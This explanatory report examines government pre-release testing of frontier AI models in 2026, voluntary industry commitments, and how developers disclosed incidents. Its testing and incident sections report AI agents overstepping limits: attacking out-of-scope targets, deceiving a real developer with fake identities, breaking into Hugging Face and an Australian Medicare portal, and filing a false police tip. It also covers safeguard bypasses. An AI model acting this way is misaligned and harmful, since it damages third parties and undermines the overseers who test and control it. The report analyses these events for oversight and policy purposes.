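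Four weeks later Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. The law firm Lewis Brisbois, in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), called it a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI down. The White House published the text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the following process:

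- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building falls into that group.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
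- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. In the best case, officials see a model on its own and then in use by a small group of customers before the public gets it.

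By its own terms, the order also cannot serve as a legal basis for mandatory licensing or government approval of new models, so an official who finds an alarming test result cannot use it to block a release. Congress could still pass a law requiring licensing or approval.

Ropes & Gray, another law firm, calls the process voluntary in form but thinks the system behind it is significant (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). That seems right, because once the NSA has staff, tests and a review period, a later government could make participation compulsory without having to build a testing program from scratch.

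The order gives the main roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They have to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which had spent almost two years testing frontier models. It also covers only hacking ability. Biological risk, which worries Hassabis more, is still handled under the separate agreements with CAISI.

### The unpublished framework

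The White House said it had finished the AI framework on time. It would not say what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The tests and thresholds are classified, but The Next Web reported that the framework itself is not, so the government could have published it.

The companies' role in writing the framework is unclear. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that all three had not yet seen the details on the morning of August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that officials briefed the companies at the White House that day and that those present agreed to the arrangement. Meta was among them, although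 it still had no testing agreement with CAISI in June.

A little of the framework's content leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

Excluding open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is most useful for these models. The government may have had other reasons, such as wanting to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, or believing that open models lag too far behind to matter.

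Some of the secrecy is defensible, because a published hacking test would help attackers and developers could train their models to pass it. Neither reason applies to the list of trusted partners or to the steps that follow a bad result. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, noted that only a select group of companies would know the details. Companies left out of the briefing had to decide whether to join a process they could not read about.

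The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, senior officials met to discuss pre-release testing under the June order, and participation was still voluntary, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported, citing Bloomberg (*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). That could change, because Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)).

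### What the tests have found

UK AISI publishes more than its American counterpart, so most of the public results are British. In a December 2025 report on trends, it said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that this was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Those figures suggest that developers had made progress, and they are much more convincing than a company's own claim would have been.

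In April 2026 UK AISI reported on Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld from general sale. The model succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network from beginning to end, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company. The findings are still evidence from outside Anthropic that supports its decision to withhold the model.

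The institute's late-September report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more worrying because the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to. It did so in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Testers used a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous hacking requests. The released version has those safeguards and refuses advanced hacking requests, so these figures do not describe what ordinary customers can do with it. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra more than three weeks before the results were public.

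Testing has also caused problems. During a UK AISI test in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated network but created fake identities to deceive a real software developer. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic disclosed this on October 23 after an internal review and said the model was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after it was told that real people were involved. Government testers evidently face the same containment problem as the companies.

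CAISI's published work has mostly covered Chinese models. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and adds that CAISI has disclosed little about its methods. These reports may be useful, but they give Americans no information about the models most of them use.

One recent exception is DualChem, a chemistry test that CAISI developed with the data company Scale AI. Each of its 600 questions could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

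Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models can learn tests that are widely shared. Scale has kept the questions in this test private for that reason. But Scale, which built the test with the government, is a private company, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

### Findings that changed a product

The best-documented cases date from 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user on its own virtual computer. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of a user's session, and the method worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to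 changes.

Anthropic described something similar the same month. British and American testers had found a general way to get past one of its main safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguard rather than patching it. Both companies wanted to look cooperative, but their accounts are specific, and a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product.

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 is the main example of government influence on a release. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and gave them its partners' details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

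An internal memo suggests that officials were closely involved. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*, which relays a report by The Information. The discussions included officials from two White House offices and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They took place before the framework existed.

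If Altman was right that OpenAI made many changes after officials raised concerns, the government changed both the product and when it was released. But neither side has published the findings or the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials caught a serious danger or delayed a good product by two weeks for little benefit.

The government went further in June when it suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it did so under export law and after Anthropic had released the models. There is no public example of a government test result alone stopping a model's release.

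### CAISI's money and staff

A government can judge a model independently only if it employs people who know how to test one. Axios reported in July 2026 that CAISI's operating budget was $15 million, below the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November, gives a lower figure of $10 million, about an eighth of what UK AISI receives. By that comparison, Britain already spends roughly what the think tank recommends for the United States, which has far more frontier developers to watch.

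CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns held the job for four days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration did not explain Fall's departure. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since.

There was a defensible reason to remove Burns. He would have supervised tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, during the company's dispute with the government. But refusing to hire from the leading developers would rule out many of the people best able to do the work, and CAISI already pays much less than those companies do.

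The centre then lost influence. In July the White House started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of security flaws across government. NDTV noted that CAISI was not among the participants, although its parent department was. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In the autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's preferred term for AI.

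By November the government had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, others thought the move might bring the centre more attention and money, and both could happen. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Without published reports, nobody outside government can check whether findings have changed.

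OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is some evidence against the idea that developers simply want weak regulators. But a well-funded tester with no power to block a release would suit a developer well, since it would provide free expert advice and some public reassurance.

### Whether testing without a veto is oversight

Pre-release testing gives governments much more information about AI models than they had about social media. Facebook's researchers studied teenage girls for years before a leak revealed the results. UK AISI can itself measure a model's hacking ability, using a version without safeguards, sometimes before any customer has used the model. No platform regulator ever had a comparable view of a feed or recommendation system before launch.

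Supporters of the voluntary approach can also argue that companies may share this much because sharing carries little risk. If a bad result could block a product worth billions, a developer's lawyers would probably want to approve every exchange with the testers. Engineers might hand over only what the law required, and the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent might have become a legal dispute. Voluntary terms are also easier to revise as models change.

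But the information leaves out some dangers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, so a government examination timed to the public launch would have come too late. Testing methods have also not kept up with agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still do something harmful in the process.

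Governments differ widely in their ability to judge models independently. UK AISI has the staff to reach its own conclusions and publishes enough for outsiders to examine some of them. CAISI has experienced testers but little money and no permanent director, and its independence from the White House is uncertain. The NSA surely has the technical skill to judge models' hacking ability, but it works in secret. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". When a test is classified and the list of models is secret, the public has to take the results on that kind of faith.

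UK AISI cannot stop a release, and the June order gives American officials no power to do so. Most developers seem to fix the flaws that testers report, because the repairs take little work and the flaws are embarrassing. The hard case is a finding that would delay a release by months while a rival prepares its own launch. Under a voluntary system, the developer decides whether to accept that delay, even though it has the most to lose from waiting.

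In June, the US government got its way without a formal veto, through a request to one company and an export order to another. Neither depended on a published standard for test results, so a developer with a safe model had no rule to cite, and the public could not tell whether officials were too strict or too lenient. OpenAI cautioned that this level of government control over access should not become permanent.

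A developer that declines a test breaks no federal law, though it may hurt its chances of winning government contracts. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, writes that the government is inviting the companies to take part rather than compelling them. The lack of compulsion matters less while every leading developer accepts, but it would matter a great deal if one of them, under financial pressure and with a dangerous model ready to sell, decided to stop.

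Much of the disagreement is about whether companies would share less if testing were mandatory, and there is little evidence yet. The EU's AI Office can now demand access to models for its own evaluations, while Britain still relies on developers' consent. If developers give the AI Office noticeably worse access than they give UK AISI, the argument for voluntary testing will be much stronger.

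## Whether companies keep their promises and report their failures

Pre-release testing in Britain and the United States depends on developers' consent, so it matters how reliably they keep their word. Companies have made public promises to governments since 2023, and outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies later did. In 2026, some developers' AI agents got into other organisations' computers, and the dates of those incidents show how quickly the developers told anyone when disclosure was mostly up to them.

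### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect unreleased models from theft. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. The three-page document did not assign anyone to check what the companies did.

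The companies' promises formally outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, but it was less clear how much they still meant. Shortly after the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments, and only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection AI said it would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

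The next promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. One of them was xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below certain thresholds. This promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 document, but each company sets its own thresholds.

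The frameworks promised in the Seoul commitments were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the leading American developers met that deadline in some form. xAI published only a draft, said it would finish the document within three months, and took until August.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most careful check on the 2023 promises is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every question and agreed about three-quarters of the time. All four discussed the disagreements until they settled on a score.

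The method is strict about evidence. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, as proof that it was keeping its promise on outside reporting. But it got no point because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

The average company satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores varied just as widely between commitments.

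| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and harm to children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Use AI for problems such as climate change, and support education about it | 35% |
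| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has a working copy of the model. The study gives two averages for the commitment to protect weights because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Either average is the lowest for any commitment, and at least ten of the 16 companies scored 0%.

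The highest average, for the commitment on AI-made images and audio, is also inflated, because several companies got full marks for having made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

For government oversight, the most important of the 30 questions is whether a company shared non-public information with a government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point, for their testing agreements with CAISI. The other 14 companies had made the same promise, Apple that July and the rest more than a year earlier. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since signed testing agreements too.

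A company can score low and still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard their model weights. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

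It is also hard to know whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. The study suggests that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments before they signed. If so, some of the promises the White House collected were for things the companies were already doing.

Other indexes cover more than one set of promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had experts grade eight AI developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or lower. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and its views make it a strict grader.

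The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which shares some researchers with the White House study, scores companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop is because the researchers made some questions harder, but there is little sign that companies became more open as their models became more capable.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

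Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on March 25, 2025, and labelled it experimental. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April, about a month after the release.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, they complained that Google's safety documents had come late and contained little about outside testing. They argued that calling a model experimental did not excuse Google if the public could already use it. They wanted the company to publish its safety evaluations by a set deadline and to name the government bodies and others that had tested each model.

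Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some by UK AISI and other outside testers.

Both sides could defend their reading because the Seoul text is vague on these points. Under the text, companies should be open about how they carry out their commitments, but it sets no date for doing so. They should also explain how outsiders such as governments are involved, "if at all". The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is most useful before people start using the model. But the complaint went no further than a letter and a reply, because no body had the authority to decide who was right.

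### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It included an unusually demanding promise to pause the training of more powerful models if the company's safety measures fell behind what the models could do. For more than two years, this promise was one of the main reasons people gave for trusting Anthropic more than its rivals.

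Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish plans for improving its safety measures and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if other developers carried on. The company also said that dangerous thresholds had proved harder than expected to detect in its models, and that the government had lost interest in regulation that might have bound every developer.

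These are serious reasons, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so openly, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so the competition was not a surprise. A pledge to pause has little value unless the company keeps it even when pausing hurts its business.

The change fits with Amodei's later argument that companies should slow down together under rules that apply to all of them. Anthropic was also still willing to hold models back, since it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale less than two months later. But the company could remove its strongest safety commitment by editing its own document, and government officials had no say.

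### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after months of reports about AI agents breaking into other people's systems, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The text is only 308 words long, according to KSL. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

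- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from getting into systems they should not enter.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor also assesses whether it works.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

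The accord begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the passage reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It says only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time, and it gives no dates or penalties. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised to.

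Under the accord, an outside auditor and a board committee would review the company's controls year-round, which the 2023 Biden commitments did not require. The accord requires less in other respects. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that it lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the Biden commitments included. The reports it does require go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives the government or the public a right to read them.

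The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. These meetings could raise competition problems, and Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow down.

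The accord got its first deadlines more than two months later. At a December 3 meeting with officials, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee meet by the same day. The deadlines make it possible to tell whether a company is late, which was not possible with most of the 2023 commitments, but there is still no penalty for missing them.

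### Outside evaluators inside the companies

About two weeks before the accord, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. This goes further than the accord, but by the second week of October neither company had announced that the arrangement was fully running. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing evaluators in. A month is not long to negotiate that kind of access, so the delay is no sign of bad faith. But the accord's auditors could easily end up replacing these evaluators, because a company could comply with the accord by hiring an auditor to review its controls a few times a year.

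Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, warned in the same report that evaluators who work in or for a company are vulnerable to pressure. Better access would not solve this problem, which financial auditors also face because the company they inspect pays their fee.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff gave critics some grounds for complaint. In early October three researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but an evaluator with employee-like access would presumably need employees to be willing to talk. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

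### When AI agents entered real systems

A promise to share information is easiest to check when something has gone wrong. In 2026, several agents went outside the limits of a test or training exercise and acted on computers belonging to others. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the victim heard | Who made it public |
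|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | By July 30 | Unclear | Anthropic, July 30 |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | Australia's prime minister, late September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Found the attack itself | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | Anthropic and the police, October 9 |

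The list is incomplete. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that discovered an attack itself and raised the alarm. Scientific American reported that the company's own AI was integral to detecting and investigating it. Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous agents but did not know which model was behind them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware at the time that its agents were hacking anyone. OpenAI worked this out four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

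OpenAI was fairly open about what came next. It published a 37-page report and admitted in the summary that the models, running with reduced safeguards, had "communicated through unauthorized channels" and "accessed third-party systems" (OpenAI). METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. It's hard to think of a social media company that let outsiders write at such length about one of its failures. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so their account leaves out the days when the company realised what had happened and decided what to say.

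The Philadelphia case was less serious. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, including a police page about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form there and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

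The police website's filters had marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it, and the police found no sign that the model had entered their systems without permission. The department still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The White House said that notifying the authorities was "not optional", although the administration had specified no penalty for failing to do so.

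### The Australian hearing

The Medicare breach led to the most direct questioning of a developer about late disclosure. At a hearing of a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on October 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his testimony by apologizing. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

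OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it not public. The Medicare data was statistical, and OpenAI said the agent had not seen any personal health records. The committee was angrier about the delay. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on September 10, in an email to a publicly listed address. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week earlier, but the government did not formally learn of the breach until the email.

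Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to those affected, and that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for technical people to contact. Both explanations are believable, and neither suggests a plan to hide the incident. But they show how a company with no set procedure can treat a government's problem as an internal engineering task. Kwon accepted that the response was "not good enough" and said that OpenAI would in future notify people even when it had only partial information.

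There was some evidence that OpenAI had already changed. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they misused the internet. The week before the hearing, this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

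Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible because criminals will use similar agents on purpose, but it must have been hard to hear from the company whose agent had got in.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

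### What the delays show

Most of the delay in these cases came before the company knew that anything had happened. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and nine more to report it. OpenAI took at least six weeks to find the Medicare breach, then between ten days and about six weeks to report it. Faster notice therefore depends on companies monitoring their own agents more closely, as well as on candour.

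Hugging Face's decision to go public about the attack it suffered also seems to have led to many of the other discoveries. OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training records after the attack, and Orr's search of Anthropic's transcripts also came after it. If Hugging Face had been worse at spotting intruders, or had kept quiet, governments might have learned much less that year.

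Once the developers started looking, they searched thoroughly. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and it has gone back as far as November 2025. Several of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed would probably have stayed unknown without these searches. The police tip, for example, was in a spam filter. By contrast, when senators asked Facebook for its research on teenagers in 2021, the company left it out of its reply.

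Outsiders see only the incidents that someone discloses, so they cannot tell a developer that has searched its records and found nothing from one that has never searched. Nobody can work out what share of incidents the companies report, or whether they disclose the least embarrassing ones first. The most open companies get the most criticism, which gives the others a reason to disclose more slowly.

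A government with a legal right to reports is in a somewhat better position. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the worst ones. But the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

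Australia had no such right and could do very little afterwards. A government review found that the Medicare breach had broken no current law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the committee that they had been free to decide whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a law that removed that choice, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

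## Cooperation under threat of penalty

Australia had no penalty to threaten when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach late. American officials had several in 2026, mostly under laws that Congress had written for other purposes, and they used some against Anthropic. Within three weeks of issuing its harshest order, the government was praising the company as a partner. A government can be both partner and adversary according to one of the best-known theories of regulation, which holds that cooperation is most reliable when the regulator can punish.

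### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, set out the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Scholars at the time disagreed about whether regulators should punish companies or persuade them. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate if a company does not respond. They drew the steps as a pyramid, which runs from the bottom up:

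1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. a criminal penalty
5. suspension of the company's licence
6. permanent removal of the licence

The bottom is the widest part because most cases should end there. A manager who knows an inspector could eventually close the factory has a good reason to listen to polite advice, so a regulator with severe powers should rarely have to use them. If officials punish first, companies that were trying to comply become resentful and share less information, but some companies will ignore officials who can only persuade.

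Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, so that friendly relations between officials and companies would not turn into collusion.

An example shows why the upper steps matter. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $10 million, and the fine for skipping it is $100 million. A developer that cares only about money will run the test if the chance of getting caught skipping it is above 10%, because the expected fine is then more than the $10 million cost of the test.

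Now suppose there is no fine, and a developer caught skipping the test loses only $15 million from bad publicity. The chance of detection then has to exceed about 67% (10 divided by 15) for the developer to comply. If officials catch one violation in four, the fine is enough to deter the developer from skipping the test, but bad publicity alone is not.

A huge penalty can also fail to deter if officials are reluctant to impose it. Suppose the only sanction is to shut down the developer's product, which would cost the developer $1 billion, and officials would dare to do so in only one of every 200 cases they detect. The expected penalty is then $5 million per detected case, so skipping a test that costs more than that saves money even if officials catch the developer every time. A regulator therefore needs the middle steps of the enforcement pyramid, which it can use without causing a crisis.

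The example leaves out conscience, and a developer that sincerely feared its own model would run the test anyway. Officials usually can't tell in advance whether a developer has such fears, so it is reasonable to start with persuasion in every case and escalate if it fails.

The political scientist John Scholz explained in 1984 how this kind of cooperation can last. He treated enforcement as a repeated game between a company and a regulator. In each round, the company complies or cuts corners, and the regulator is either flexible or strict about every detail. If they played only once, the company would be tempted to cut corners when the regulator was flexible, and the regulator would be tempted to collect easy penalties from a company that had been open with it. Both would end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

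When a regulator deals with the same company repeatedly, it can start out flexible, turn strict after it catches the company cutting corners, and relax again once the company complies. A company that expects to face the same regulator for years will usually prefer continued flexibility to a one-time saving from cutting corners. This works only if the regulator can see what the company is doing and the company knows what will trigger a penalty and what will end it.

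### The Fable 5 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking requests and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

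Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past some of those safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests.

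Officials spoke to Amodei several times, and the Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. In the letter, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

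The government blamed Anthropic for the outcome. David Sacks, then advising the White House, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he had refused. Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said its response had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

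In the letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a different reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but it could not establish the basis for their suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

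Anthropic said officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software weaknesses without any bypass. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models.

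In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to act and Amodei disputed how serious the flaw was. The accounts differ on whether he refused to fix it, and outsiders have no record of the calls.

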